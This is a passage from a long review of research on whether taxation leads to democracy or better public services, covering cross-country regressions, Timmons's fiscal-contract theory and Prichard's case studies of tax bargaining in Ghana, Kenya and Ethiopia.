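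The estimated effect of taxation on democracy depends heavily on the model, as a comparison of Khan with Prichard and colleagues shows, so citing either estimate alone means relying on a choice of model. Khan's theory predicts that an extra dollar of tax revenue helps democracy exactly as much as an extra dollar of resource income harms it. Khan's fixed-effects estimate for taxes equals a gain of 0.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100 for each extra percentage point of GDP collected in tax. Prichard and colleagues' fixed-effects model covers almost the same years but implies a long-run loss of 0.6 points. Khan used World Bank tax data and different controls, and did not include an earlier democracy score. Prichard and colleagues consider their own fixed-effects estimates biased, so the comparison is not a reason to prefer the negative figure.

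### The dispute over oil

Most research on windfalls and democracy has measured oil production rather than taxes. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo assembled figures on countries' resource income going back to 1800 and found no consistent sign that this income harms democracy. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014, using the same data, and found that the harm appears after 1980 if the analysis allows three or five years for the income to take effect.

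Prichard and colleagues report that Andersen and Ross link this change to the two oil crises of the 1970s and to the nationalization of oil in many countries. If so, the dispute supports the emphasis on government revenue, because oil does not give a government much independence from taxpayers if a foreign company keeps most of the profit. Haber and Menaldo had direct figures on governments' dependence on resource revenue for only 18 countries, and even in those countries the correlation between that dependence and resource income was just 0.65.

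Prichard and colleagues (2018) conclude that resource wealth harms democracy mainly by changing the composition of government revenue. They also find that oil does more damage than minerals, and attribute this to governments being better at turning oil into revenue. This is evidence against the idea that resource extraction itself makes countries less democratic, for example through its effect on the rest of the economy.

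When Prichard and colleagues applied Haber and Menaldo's statistical model to the new data, non-tax revenue still reduced democracy in the long run, and taxes had no significant long-run effect. In the short run, a rise in taxes went with a rise in democracy, and non-tax revenue made no difference. This short-run result is one of the study's better pieces of evidence that taxation leads to representation, but democratization could equally have caused the rise in taxes.

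Michael Herb raised a different objection in 2005. Researchers usually hold national income constant, so they compare an oil state with other rich countries, most of which are democracies. But without its oil, the state might be poor, and many poor countries are autocracies too. Herb subtracted resource wealth from GDP before making the comparison, and the negative association disappeared.

This objection partly applies to Prichard and colleagues' results, because they control for ordinary GDP per person. In system GMM, the coefficient on non-tax revenue is −26 with that control and −17 without it, and the −17 estimate is only weakly significant. In the mean group model, the control makes almost no difference. Leaving out income is not the same as Herb's correction, but the smaller GMM estimate suggests that the choice of comparison countries accounts for some of the estimated harm.

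Researchers also disagree about whether windfalls threaten democracies or only keep autocracies in place. Morrison found that non-tax revenue makes both kinds of regime more stable. David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Clark found that resource wealth prolongs autocracies but has little effect on democracies. With the new revenue data, Prichard and colleagues got a similar result. An autocracy whose non-tax revenue was 2 percent of GDP had a 4.2 percent chance of becoming a democracy in a given year. At 10 percent of GDP the chance was 1.6 percent, and at 20 percent it was 0.4 percent. If those chances stayed constant for a decade, about 35 percent of the first group would democratize, 15 percent of the second and 4 percent of the third.

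For existing democracies, non-tax revenue alone made little difference. The yearly risk of becoming an autocracy rose from about 1 to 2 percent as that revenue went from 2 to 20 percent of GDP. The share of revenue that came from taxes mattered more, with the risk below 1 percent for a democracy that got 90 percent of its revenue from taxes and about 7 percent for one that got only 20 percent.

The second comparison is close to the worry about a democracy that stops taxing its citizens, but it is imprecise because the data contain few transitions to autocracy and hardly any democracies that rely so little on taxes. The confidence interval around the 7 percent figure runs from zero to 19 percent. The estimated effect of non-tax revenue on democracies also depends on how democracy is defined and how long a lag is used. The evidence that windfalls help autocracies last is therefore much stronger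 than the evidence that they destroy democracies.

### Looking for an outside cause of taxation

None of these methods deals fully with the possibility that democracy affects taxes, or that something else affects both. A sound instrumental variable could.

Baskaran found the mild positive effect in a panel of 122 countries between 1981 and 2008. The study's instruments were new value-added taxes and new revenue authorities, which are agencies that collect taxes outside the finance ministry.

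Governments often adopted value-added tax when they were short of money, as Ghana's did in 1995 under pressure from the IMF and in response to a worsening budget. This weakens the case for treating the tax as an outside event, which is based on its spread from country to country with encouragement from international organizations. A fiscal crisis can weaken a regime whether or not it adopts a new tax, and international lenders may also demand spending cuts or privatization at the same time. And since recent autocracies tend to adopt modern tax systems before they democratize, as Kato and Tanaka observe, a new tax may precede democratization without causing it.

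Revenue authorities are even harder to defend as an instrument. Governments choose to create them, and a government that wants an independent tax agency may also want other reforms that strengthen institutions. It is also unclear whether the authorities raise much additional revenue.

Dom (2018), in *Taxation and accountability in sub-Saharan Africa*, shares the doubt about revenue authorities and reports that Baskaran's effect disappears when African countries are left out. Taxation may have this effect only where governments have few other ways to raise revenue. But many African countries held their first competitive elections in the 1990s, when donors were pressing for both tax and political reform. That pressure would link taxes and democracy in Africa even if taxpayers had no influence.

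In 2013, Thushyanthan Baskaran and Arne Bigsten used the share of manufactured goods in exports as an instrument for taxation and found no effect of taxation on the quality of African governments. According to Prichard and colleagues, manufacturing predicts tax revenue only weakly. It may also improve government directly, by creating a larger middle class.

### Taxes and elections in Africa

*Taxation and accountability in sub-Saharan Africa* (Dom, Morrissey and Tagem, 2023), which extends Dom's earlier paper of the same name, is the most detailed test for a single region. It covers up to 47 countries from 1980 to 2019. The outcome is vertical accountability, a score from 0 to 100 for how well citizens can hold their government to account through elections and political parties. This score matches the claim more closely than a general democracy score does, because the claim is about how taxpayers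 gain power over rulers.

With fixed effects for countries and years, each additional percentage point of GDP collected in taxes was associated with an accountability score 0.23 points higher. Average tax revenue rose from 12 to 15 percent of GDP over the period, which would account for about 0.8 points. The average accountability score rose by 7 points, so taxation explains roughly a tenth of the improvement. For comparison, Burundi's score fell by more than five points in 2015, when the president ran for a disputed third term and the government violently suppressed protests.

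This finding differs from that of Ross, whose models showed no effect of the tax burden. Taxes also have a clear effect here while non-tax revenue does not, which is the reverse of the pattern in Prichard and colleagues' results. One reason may be that Dom and colleagues count corporate taxes on resource companies as taxes, so their tax variable includes some windfall revenue. They do report a negative effect of non-tax revenue when they control for total revenue. But if the total is fixed, more non-tax revenue means less tax, so this restates the tax result.

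Direct taxes had a larger coefficient than indirect taxes, 0.34 against 0.21. Experiments on tax visibility give reason to expect such a gap, but the difference here is too small to be statistically reliable. Dom and colleagues suggest that people respond to the overall tax burden, and that the businesses that remit indirect taxes may pressure the government on their own behalf.

They also looked for effects on courts, on checks between government institutions, and on oversight by the media and civil society. They found none, and take this as a sign that taxation works through voters. But the result could also be evidence against tax bargaining, because taxpayers who organize to make demands would presumably strengthen civil society. The scores for these outcomes also change very slowly from year to year, which makes any effect harder to detect.

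To address causation, Dom and colleagues used two kinds of economic shock as instruments for tax revenue. The first was changes in the terms of trade, which are the prices of a country's exports relative to those of its imports. The second was an index of exchange-rate pressure, which shows up as a fall in the currency's value or a loss of the foreign reserves that the central bank spends to defend it. The terms of trade did not predict tax revenue, so the analysis relies on exchange-rate pressure, which lowers revenue. The resulting estimates range from 0.5 to 0.7 accountability points for each percentage point of GDP in tax revenue, two to three times the fixed-effects estimate.

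Exchange-rate pressure can affect politics in other ways. A falling currency makes imported food and fuel more expensive, which can cause protests regardless of what people pay in tax. It can also force a government to borrow from lenders who attach political conditions. If a frightened ruler responds by restricting the opposition, tax revenue and accountability would fall together without one causing the other, and the estimate would be too high. Dom and colleagues acknowledge that military regimes are more likely than one-party states to democratize after economic shocks, which would push the estimate in the other direction.

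They controlled for economic growth and trade, and found no sign that shocks in presidential election years distort the results. These checks help, but they do not cover inflation, unrest or pressure from lenders. The instruments also passed a standard validity test, but that test checks whether two instruments give similar estimates, and it has little power when one of them barely affects taxes.

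A more basic problem is that this instrument does not match the theory. When a currency crisis cuts tax revenue, nobody has negotiated a lower rate, and many people will not know that the state is collecting less. It is hard to see why they would demand less of the government, or why elections would get worse so quickly. A second technique, which uses statistical patterns in the errors instead of outside shocks, gave estimates between 0.05 and 0.22. The fixed-effects estimate of 0.23 is therefore probably closer to the truth than the larger ones, and it may still be too high.

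### Which comes first?

Prichard and colleagues found that a country's past taxes help predict its democracy score, after accounting for its past scores, and that past democracy helps predict taxes. This test establishes only the order of events, because a third factor could affect one before the other. But the results mean that some of the correlation between taxes and democracy probably comes from democratic governments collecting more tax.

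Data from a much longer period suggest the same. Savoia, Sen and Tagem (2022), in *Constraints on the executive and tax revenues in the long run*, followed 31 countries from 1800 to 2012. They compared how far courts and legislatures could check the government with the amount and type of taxes it collected. They found that the two are cointegrated, meaning that they may drift apart for some years but return to a stable long-run relationship. The relationship is clearest for direct taxes and absent for trade taxes.

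If two series are cointegrated, researchers can test which one adjusts after a gap opens between them. Savoia and colleagues found that taxes, especially income tax, mostly adjust to the limits on rulers. Their explanation is that people are more willing to fund a government, and governments are more willing to build effective tax offices, when no narrow group can take the money. Taxes also have some influence on the limits on rulers, as the theory of tax bargaining predicts.

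Of the 31 countries, all but Australia, Japan and New Zealand are in Western Europe or the Americas. In earlier work with Morrissey, Tagem found that vertical accountability does not directly predict how much tax African countries are able to collect, so the order in which taxation and accountability develop may differ between regions. The data also begin in 1800, after many European parliaments had formed, so they cannot show how those parliaments began. They are more informative about what sustains taxation in countries that already have strong legislatures. If their governments can tax heavily because citizens already have power over them, the correlation between taxes and democracy overstates how much democracy those countries would lose by taxing less.

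## Timmons on whether governments serve those who pay

The political scientist Jeffrey Timmons thinks taxpayers may win services from their rulers, rather than the democracy or check on power that the cross-national tests assume. In his view of the fiscal contract, a government provides services to whoever funds it, with or without elections. Timmons (2005), in *The Fiscal Contract*, tested this idea on about ninety countries and found that groups tend to get what they pay for. If so, a government that needs its taxpayers has to please them but need not give them any share in its decisions.

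### Separate bargains with rich and poor

Timmons begins by asking why people pay taxes at all. A summary of Timmons's dissertation, *The fiscal contract* (2003), uses the example of the United States, where penalties for evasion are so mild that people who cared only about money would report no income. Most Americans report it anyway. Timmons argues that many citizens decide how much to pay by judging what they get from the government. The government and its taxpayers are therefore in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better over time if neither cheats. If the government takes the money and delivers nothing, people evade more the next year.

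Different groups want different things, so a government can make a separate bargain with each. Timmons assumes that poorer people especially want basic public services and that the rich especially want secure property. Surveys give this assumption some support. In the 2004 American election study, 57 percent of people in the poorest 15 percent preferred government health insurance, compared with 29 percent of those in the richest 5 percent.

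The theory therefore predicts that countries that tax the rich more will protect property better, and that countries that tax the poor more will have better basic services. Other theories of the state predict different outcomes. If one class has captured the government, it should tax the other class and spend the money on itself. If rulers do as they like, there should be no connection between who pays and who benefits. Timmons concedes that game theory cannot show which prediction is right, because each outcome can be stable under reasonable assumptions.

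### Who pays which tax

Testing the prediction requires knowing who bears each tax, which economists call its incidence. Nobody has measured incidence for ninety countries, so Timmons used the type of tax as a stand-in. He counted taxes on goods and services as taxes on the poor, and taxes on income and profits as taxes on the rich.

Treating income taxes as taxes on the rich is reasonable in developing countries, where most people earn too little to owe them. Until shortly before the late 1990s, Brazilians paid no income tax unless they earned more than three times the country's income per person. In Ecuador, Nicaragua and Guatemala, the threshold was about ten times income per person.

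Taxes on goods and services are a less reliable guide to who pays. They take a larger share of a poor family's income, because poor families spend nearly everything they earn. But the rich spend more, so they pay more in total. If the richest tenth does 40 percent of the taxed spending, it pays 40 percent of a flat value-added tax, and a government that wants the revenue has a reason to keep them happy too. Poor people may also buy from street sellers who charge no tax, while a company may pass its profit tax on to its workers by paying lower wages. Mistakes about who pays make it hard to tell whom a government is rewarding. But they would usually make the contrast between the two kinds of tax look weaker, so they are unlikely to have created the pattern Timmons found.

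Timmons measured the protection of property with a rating by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, and data on how cumbersome it is to collect on a bad check or evict a tenant through the courts. The measures of basic services were infant mortality, life expectancy, immunization rates and public spending on health. Timmons left out education because it was unclear that poorer people wanted it more than others did.

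### The estimates

In 1975, a country that raised the most from taxes on goods and services would have had 24 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births and a life expectancy 6.1 years longer than a nearly identical country that raised the least. In 1995, the country that taxed the rich most would have scored one point higher on Heritage's property rights rating than the one that taxed them least, a difference of about one standard deviation. Total revenue made no difference to health or property rights, so the type of tax mattered more than the amount.

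Those figures compare extremes. A one-standard-deviation increase in taxes on goods and services was associated with a rise in life expectancy of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly one to two and a half years given how much life expectancy varied across countries in 1995.

Timmons (2006) gives a more detailed breakdown in the supplementary tables for *The Fiscal Contract*. The figures below are for 59 countries in 1995, with national income, population, land area, urbanization and democracy held constant. Stars mark estimates significant at the 5 percent level.

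| One more percentage point of GDP from taxes on | Infant mortality | Public health spending (points of GDP) | Measles immunization (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goods and services | −2.8% | +0.10 | +0.93* |
| Income and profits | +0.3% | −0.02 | −1.01* |
| Wages, for social security | −3.3%* | +0.21* | −0.46 |
| Trade | +6.3%* | +0.06 | −1.21 |

The row for trade fits the theory poorly. Timmons reports that poorer people tend to bear trade taxes too, since importers pass them on in prices, so under the theory these taxes should also buy services. Instead, they are associated with higher infant mortality. Differences in state capacity are a simpler explanation and fit every row except the second. Taxes on sales and wages require good records and trained officials, whereas a government can tax trade with a few customs posts at its ports. A capable state will collect more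 of the difficult taxes and also vaccinate more children, even if it has made no bargain with taxpayers. Controlling for national income removes only part of this effect, because equally rich countries can have very different civil services.

The result for taxes on the rich is also hard to explain with the theory, which predicts that they will have no effect on basic services. By Timmons's estimates, the country that relied on them most in 1975 would have had a life expectancy 6.7 years shorter than the one that relied on them least. Perhaps a government that depends on a few rich taxpayers neglects everyone else. Or the category may include large payments from oil and mining companies, which are closer to windfall revenue. However, fuel exports did not predict taxes on the rich in the 53 countries Timmons checked.

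Timmons also followed eighteen rich democracies from 1975 to 1995. Each additional percentage point of GDP in taxes on goods and services was associated with 0.91 points more social spending in the long run, while taxes on income and profits had no clear effect. But when Timmons added country fixed effects, the long-run figures became 0.47 for goods and services and 0.41 for income and profits, which are statistically indistinguishable. Within a given rich country, new revenue from either kind of tax seems to fund social programs, as we would expect from ordinary budgeting regardless of who bears the tax.

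### Services may come before taxes

The correlation could also arise because services lead people to pay taxes. Timmons's theory requires this to some extent, since taxpayers are supposed to comply once they see results. But a government may build a welfare state for some other reason, such as pressure from unions, and then choose consumption taxes to fund it because they raise a lot of money. The spending would then explain the taxes without any bargain with taxpayers. Among the rich democracies, the strongest correlate of consumption taxes that Timmons found was social spending, with a correlation of 0.75.

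Timmons could not find a good instrument for taxation. A model that used each country's earlier taxes as instruments gave results in the predicted direction, but it had 627 instruments for 127 countries, which makes the standard test of validity almost uninformative. Timmons also showed that tax systems are hard to predict. Income, urbanization, democracy and a few other characteristics explained only 29 percent of the variation in taxes on goods and services across 86 countries. That doesn't establish that taxes came first, because something unmeasured could account for the other 71 percent and also improve services.

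There is therefore good evidence that countries which tax consumption heavily have better basic services than other countries at the same income level, but much weaker evidence that their governments provide those services in exchange for the taxes.

### Compliance without a vote

The pattern matters for representation because Timmons found it in non-democracies as well as democracies. Elections seem to help, since democracies had lower infant mortality than autocracies with the same revenue. But autocracies that taxed ordinary people also served them better than autocracies that didn't. The main exceptions were India and democracies that later failed, where consumption taxes had no relationship with services.

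Later work on value-added tax supports this. Kato and Tanaka (2018), in *Human Development without Democratic Accountability*, followed 170 countries from 1970 to 2007, using country fixed effects. Infant mortality fell after countries with weak or no elections adopted the tax, but the tax made no significant difference where elections already gave citizens real power. This is close to direct evidence that taxation can lead to services without representation.

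Kato and Tanaka estimated that more of the effect came from the government's ability to make businesses comply with the law than from extra revenue. They think registering firms and checking their accounts makes the whole administration more effective. That fits the explanation based on state capacity at least as well as it fits a bargain between a ruler and taxpayers.

The small model of the ruler's choice shows why services might replace representation. In the example with no windfall, the ruler collected 40 by refusing a concession and 70 by granting citizens a say. Because the ruler also valued control, 70 with a say was worth only as much as about 52 without one. If the ruler can also raise payments to 70 by running clinics that cost 10, that leaves 60, which is better than 52, so the ruler builds clinics and keeps full control. The ruler prefers to grant a say only if the services cost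 more than about 18. Taxation has made this government responsive but has not led to representation, because the ruler can raise payments without conceding a say.

Brazil is an example of how far governments can go to serve those who pay. According to Timmons, Brazilian governments had broken their promises so often that tax evasion was enormous, and people would accept new taxes only if the law reserved the money for purposes they wanted, notably health care, education and pensions. These earmarked taxes supplied under 15 percent of the central government's revenue in 1960 and about half by 2000. Earmarking increased under both civilian governments and the military regime that ruled for about twenty of those years. Taxpayers had won a lasting limit on how rulers could spend their money, which is a larger concession than public services alone but still falls short of political representation.

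### Whether taxpayers settle for services

A ruler who agrees to provide services in return for taxes can later stop providing them. The political scientist Wilson Prichard, who studied tax bargaining in Ghana, Kenya and Ethiopia, uses this weakness to argue that services are often only a stage on the way to accountability. As Dom explains the argument, a government may calm a tax protest by giving people what they want, but doing so creates pressure to make the arrangement permanent through accountability.

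In the model, this means that people who distrust the ruler will pay less for services than for a say. Suppose they expect the clinics to close after a few years and pay only 55 of the 100 billed. After paying for the clinics, the ruler keeps 45, which is less than the 52 he would keep by granting a say. Prichard's reply therefore depends on how much taxpayers trust a ruler they cannot remove. A ruler with a long record of delivering services may never face a demand for a say.

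Timmons has since moved closer to this position. In *Representation and Taxation in the American South, 1820–1910*, Jensen, Pardelli and Timmons (2023) hold that people pay taxes willingly only if something, such as an assembly or a party, can bind the government. They studied fourteen states where a small class of planters owned most of the wealth and bore most of the property tax. Before the Civil War, property taxes rose substantially only in states where slaveholding districts held more than their share of legislative seats. The planters there wanted railroads and could be confident of controlling how the money was spent.

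After the war, the federal army protected Black voters in much of the South, and property taxes rose over the planters' resistance. They fell again once the federal government withdrew its support in 1877. Around 1890 most of these states began taking the vote away from Black citizens and some poor whites. With their power secure, the planters again accepted higher taxes and spent some of the money on universities.

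This history supports Prichard on one point, since the planters did not accept a ruler's word and wanted control of the spending. It does not support the broader claim that taxation brings representation to citizens in general, because the taxpayers' control depended on excluding other people. Jensen and colleagues add that planters had reason not to tax poor whites heavily, since poor whites might then rebel or demand representation. If the planters reasoned this way, they avoided doing so because they believed taxation could lead to representation.

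The income tax seems to have spread in a similar way. Andersson (2022), in *Fiscal capacity in non-democratic states*, found that 53 of 77 countries with a permanent personal income tax had introduced it when they were neither democratic nor at war. Among up to 25 autocracies between 1870 and 2012, those whose legislatures could monitor the ruler collected more income tax. These legislatures reassured the elites whose support the ruler needed, and who feared that a tax office able to inspect their incomes might be used against them.

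In both cases, rich taxpayers gained an institution. They are few and can organize, and a ruler who loses their support may lose office. Shoppers who pay value-added tax are numerous and scattered, so there is less reason to expect them to turn better services into political rights.

### Which taxes democracies collect

Timmons (2010), in *Taxation and Representation in Recent History*, tested whether democracy changes the kinds of taxes that governments collect, using data on about 100 countries between 1970 and 1999. Democracies collected more in regressive taxes on consumption, which take a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. Democracy made no difference to taxes on income and capital. The standard economic model of voting suggests that ordinary people would tax the rich if they gained power, because most voters earn less than the average income and so gain from taxing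 high incomes and sharing out the proceeds.

The fiscal contract would predict this result, because a new democracy has to serve poorer citizens, and they pay for the services through taxes on what they buy. But here representation comes first and the taxes follow, so the finding is another case of reverse causation.

Seelkopf and Lierse (2017), in *Taxation and Redistribution in Autocratic and Democratic Regimes*, reached a different conclusion using data from a longer period. They recorded when up to 92 countries first adopted four major taxes, going back to the early nineteenth century. Democracies were no more likely than autocracies to adopt a new tax, but they were more likely to adopt the progressive ones, on incomes and inheritances. The two findings may be compatible, because Seelkopf and Lierse date the law that created each tax, while Timmons measures how much money it raised.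 By 1970 many countries already had an income tax, and a new democracy that needed more revenue could turn to consumption taxes.

Governments' behavior since 2000 fits the idea that representation makes such taxes easier to raise. Limberg's *Building a Tax State in the 21st Century* found that democracies tend to raise value-added tax rates when public finances are in trouble, while autocracies mostly don't. Limberg argues that autocrats gain less from an increase relative to the political risk. An autocrat who forgoes the increase for that reason is taking the threat of tax resistance seriously, but isn't offering representation in exchange for revenue.

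### Autocracies that taxed before they democratized

Many autocracies had nevertheless already adopted value-added tax. Kato and Tanaka (2019) studied 143 developing countries from 1960 to 2007 and counted 29 that became democracies after introducing it. Most Western European countries, by contrast, were settled democracies before the tax existed. Autocrats apparently adopted it without bargaining with their citizens, so taxation might seem to be no longer connected to representation.

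Kato and Tanaka conclude that it has not. With country fixed effects, the odds that a country was a democracy were about three times higher once it had a value-added tax. They argue that the tax is less hidden than economists suppose. It raises prices across the whole economy and forces businesses to keep expensive records, so both shoppers and traders have reason to object. It also gives the rich less reason to fear democracy, because a flat tax on consumption takes little from them.

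They looked for signs of this process in riots. In countries with a value-added tax, but not in those without one, more riots in one year went with a higher likelihood of democracy in the next. The comparison gives more weight to countries without the tax that resembled those with it in income, resource wealth and other measured ways. But the data count riots of every kind, so the rioters may have been angry about something else.

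Other results are less favorable. When Kato and Tanaka measured value-added tax by the revenue it raised instead of by whether it existed, the fixed-effects estimate was no longer significant, though missing data left only 240 observations. Total tax revenue had no significant effect either, which agrees with Ross's finding on the tax burden. Since governments rarely abolish value-added tax, the main variable switches from 0 to 1 and usually stays there. Any other lasting change around the same time, such as in a government's dependence on foreign lenders, could produce the same estimate. The models control for time trends, trade and democracy in neighboring countries, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

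The two studies by Kato and Tanaka are also hard to reconcile. In the 2018 study, autocracies that adopted the tax became better at keeping infants alive. In the 2019 article, citizens of such autocracies rebel because the government takes more without giving enough in return. Kato and Tanaka treat these as a short-term and a long-term effect. But on Ross's cost–benefit model, better services should have reduced the demand for representation, unless they improved by less than taxes rose.

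Neither study measures whether services kept pace with taxes in the countries that became democratic, although doing so would help decide between Timmons's original theory and Prichard's reply. If services can keep taxpayers from demanding representation, autocracies that taxed and provided services should have lasted longer than those that taxed without providing them. If services instead lead people to want guarantees, providing services should have done little to keep those autocracies in power.

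## Prichard's comparison of Ghana, Kenya and Ethiopia

Cross-country data can show that a new tax came before better services or freer elections, but not whether officials made those changes because taxpayers pressured them. In a case study, a researcher can look for the steps in between, such as who objected to the tax, what they did about it, and what ministers feared would happen if they ignored the objections.

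In *Taxation, Responsiveness and Accountability in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2015), Prichard looked for those steps in Ghana from 1981 to 2008, Kenya from 1963 to 2008 and Ethiopia from 1974 to 2008. Prichard concludes that reliance on taxes made governments more responsive and accountable because it gave taxpayers more political power, but that this often took a long time and depended heavily on circumstances.

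Prichard had explained the method in an earlier paper on Ghana, *The Politics of Taxation and Implications for Accountability in Ghana 1981–2008* (2009). Prichard first used budgets, histories and interviews to work out why each major tax changed when it did, then asked whether the government had given taxpayers anything in return. Scholars had written little about the politics of Ghanaian taxation, so interviews supplied much of the history. The interviews also let Prichard ask politicians, officials and campaigners whether they had seen themselves as bargaining. The whole book draws on about 120 interviews.

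Prichard left out countries rich in natural resources because they collect too little tax for a researcher to observe taxation's effects directly. He chose Ghana because tax collection there had improved more since 1983, and for longer, than in any other country in sub-Saharan Africa. If taxation leads to bargaining anywhere in the region, it should do so in Ghana, so the country is a poor guide to how common bargaining is. In the 2009 paper, he also counts any willingness to meet citizens' demands as accountability, though this is closer to responsiveness.

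### Three routes from a tax to a concession

The simplest route is direct bargaining, which Prichard (2016) describes in *What Have We Learned About Tax and Governance?* as governments and taxpayers making reciprocal commitments. Direct bargaining can be over an indirect tax, as it was in Ghana. It also includes cases where the two sides never meet, but a government that expects trouble offers something in advance.

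Bargaining can also be indirect. Taxpayers who cannot negotiate may evade taxes or block every increase until the government runs short of money and either reforms or loses office. A tax dispute may also lead people to form associations that go on to make other demands, sometimes years later.

### Ghana's value-added tax

In the early 1990s Ghana's government badly needed money. It had given in to many of the public-sector unions' demands before the 1992 elections. The IMF and the World Bank considered this reckless and stopped their aid until 1994. Jerry Rawlings, who had taken power in a coup at the end of 1981, won the presidential election. The opposition called that vote flawed and boycotted the parliamentary election, so Rawlings's party dominated parliament.

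The government first tried to raise revenue by doubling the price of petrol in two steps, since much of the price was tax. It imposed the first increase in January 1993, days before the new parliament opened. When it asked parliament to approve the second, members of its own party helped to reject it, which one policymaker told Prichard came as a shock.

In 1995 Ghana's government replaced the sales tax with a value-added tax of 17.5 percent. The opposition parties had no seats in parliament, so they formed the Alliance for Change and organized street protests. The protests drew more than 100,000 people, and several died. The government repealed the tax, and the dispute contributed to the resignation of the long-serving finance minister, Kwesi Botchwey.

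The next budget did not mention value-added tax. Rawlings won again in 1996, and this time the opposition ran for parliament and took seats. Even members of the government had come to think they were better off with their opponents inside parliament than outside it.

In the late 1990s the government brought the tax back at 10 percent, below the existing sales tax of 15 percent, and spent heavily to explain it to the public. This time there was little protest. But officials had already agreed with the IMF to raise the rate later. When talk of a 2.5-point increase caused an outcry, the government promised the revenue to a new education fund. The next government added another 2.5 points in 2003, under a different name, and reserved the revenue for national health insurance.

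Ghanaians were therefore paying 15 percent eight years after the protests, only 2.5 points less than the rate they had rejected. In return, they had two funds for services they wanted. Most of the officials and other participants Prichard interviewed saw the funds as a political tactic to prevent a repeat of 1995. This is good evidence for the step in the argument where governments make concessions to taxpayers, and no regression could have provided it.

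The government only partly kept its promises. Total spending on health and education rose by more than the new taxes brought in, so at first the government was not simply using them to replace existing funding. But in the education fund's first two years, the central government kept much of the money. After a public backlash, it agreed to treat this as a loan and repay it. Taxpayers did worse with a later tax on mobile phone calls. The government said the revenue would create jobs for young people but reserved only 20 percent for that purpose, and the public largely didn't notice.

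It is harder to show that the tax changed Ghana's representative institutions. Ghana had held elections three years before the value-added tax, so the tax did not create those institutions. The protests may have made parliament more inclusive by persuading both sides that the opposition's election boycott had been a mistake. But the opposition also had another reason to run in 1996, because the boycott had left it without seats. People who marched in 1995 also said that the tax triggered the protests but that their grievances were much broader.

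### Kenyans who did not pay

Kenya also introduced a value-added tax in the 1990s and met little opposition, according to *Negotiating Tax and Accounting for It*, Odhiambo's review of Prichard's book. A new value-added tax is therefore not enough on its own to cause street protests. Open disputes over any tax were rare in Kenya up to 2008. The government introduced electronic registers to record sales for tax purposes despite some resistance. Members of parliament and other elites rejected a capital gains tax, a decision that mainly benefited people with capital.

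Kenyans resisted more quietly. Tax collection declined in the 1990s after the return of multiparty politics, which Prichard attributes partly to opponents of President Daniel arap Moi trying to weaken the government's finances. The government that won the 2002 election inherited an empty treasury but had the public's goodwill. It linked new revenue to popular programs, including free schooling and a fund that gave each constituency money for local projects. In the book's last chapter, *Looking forward*, Prichard calls this informal earmarking, because the government announced what the money was for without permanently reserving any tax for that purpose.

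This account is hard to confirm because people who evade taxes rarely explain why. Some Kenyans may have wanted to deprive the government of revenue, but others may have wanted to keep their money, and a weak economy would have cut revenue in any case. A term limit also required Moi to leave office.

Ghana offers a better-documented example of the same route. In the late 1990s Rawlings's government was so unpopular that it could not raise the price of petrol, and ended up subsidizing it. The deficit grew, public spending suffered, and the ruling party lost the 2000 election. The new government raised petrol prices and taxes sharply in 2001 with little resistance. The economic need was much the same under both governments, so Prichard has good reason to think trust made the difference. He treats the shortage of revenue as one of several reasons for the ruling party's defeat, and notes that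 this kind of pressure gives the most influence to the people who pay the most tax.

### Associations that outlived a tax dispute

Ghana's traders formed a national union around 1990 during protests against new market taxes in Accra. The union later worked on education and working conditions in the markets. Manufacturers organized because they had to pay value-added tax on imported materials and wait for a refund until they had sold the finished goods, which tied up their money. Their association hired more staff, won a change in the rules, and later pressed for better economic policy and a more open political process.

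Organizations of this kind can also serve their leaders at the members' expense. The Ghanaian transport union, whose leaders were close to Rawlings's party, agreed to collect its members' taxes and pass them on. Drivers came to believe the leaders were pocketing much of the money. In 2003 the new government ended the arrangement and had drivers buy a tax sticker directly, which raised more revenue and which many drivers preferred. Businesses may also seek private favors. Dom suggests that the apparent growth of tax exemptions across Africa shows governments becoming more responsive to a few business interests.

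### Higher taxes without a bargain

Rawlings's military government had raised taxes before 1992 without giving taxpayers much in return. When it took power, government revenue was below 5 percent of GDP, and by the end of the 1980s taxes alone brought in about 12 percent. Much of the early increase came from citizens' committees that looked for conspicuously rich people and made them pay what they owed. A senior tax official recalled that the government "put the fear of God in them," and the committees often acted with little regard for the law.

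There was little or no public protest. Cocoa farmers, who supported the government, got higher prices and lower taxes, but the people who paid the new income taxes gained no say in how the government spent the money. As in the small model of the ruler's choice, a government that could already collect its taxes had little to gain from making concessions. Former officials generally did not think the new taxes had caused the later political agitation.

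In Ethiopia, Prichard found almost no open conflict over national taxes and no direct bargaining, although negotiation was possible in the regions. Business associations explained tax rules to their members but seldom lobbied to change them. After the 2005 elections, the government faced an unhappy public and cut tax collection sharply. Prichard thinks continued foreign aid helped make this possible and may have freed the government from having to bargain.

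That is plausible, but the case is ambiguous, because a tax cut is a concession to unhappy taxpayers even though it gives them no voice. The government may have taken the threat of resistance seriously and had enough aid to choose the easiest response.

### When taxpayers could bargain

From these histories Prichard draws five conditions that make bargaining more likely. The table gives evidence from the three countries for each.

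| Condition | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The government is under pressure for revenue | Kenya's government collected more tax after aid fell in the early 1990s. Ethiopia's still had aid in 2005 and could cut taxes. |
| Taxpayers are able to resist | Ghanaian cocoa farmers smuggled more and planted less when the state took too much. Rawlings's government later gave them a larger share of the world price. |
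| Taxpayers can act together | Businesses in Ghana and Kenya made more demands in common once governments enforced taxes evenly. |
| There are institutions in which to bargain | Ghana's opposition fought the value-added tax in the streets when it had no seats, and dealt with it in parliament when it did. |
| People notice the tax | Ghanaians repeatedly protested over petrol prices. They barely reacted when the government slipped in a large petrol tax during the 1991 Gulf War. |

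If a large company can get a private exemption through a friend in government, it has no need to join its competitors in asking for better government. Once every company has to pay, they have a shared interest in acting together. Governments in Ghana and Kenya often cut tax rates while enforcing them more evenly, so Prichard attributes the new demands to equal treatment rather than heavier taxes.

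World petrol prices jumped during the Gulf War and then fell, but Ghana's government kept the pump price high and took the difference as tax, which rose from 16.5 percent of the price in early 1990 to 47.8 percent by mid-1991. Yet a value-added tax, which economists usually regard as hidden, caused the largest protests of the period, because politicians drew attention to it. A tax's visibility therefore depends on who campaigns against it as well as on how the government collects it.

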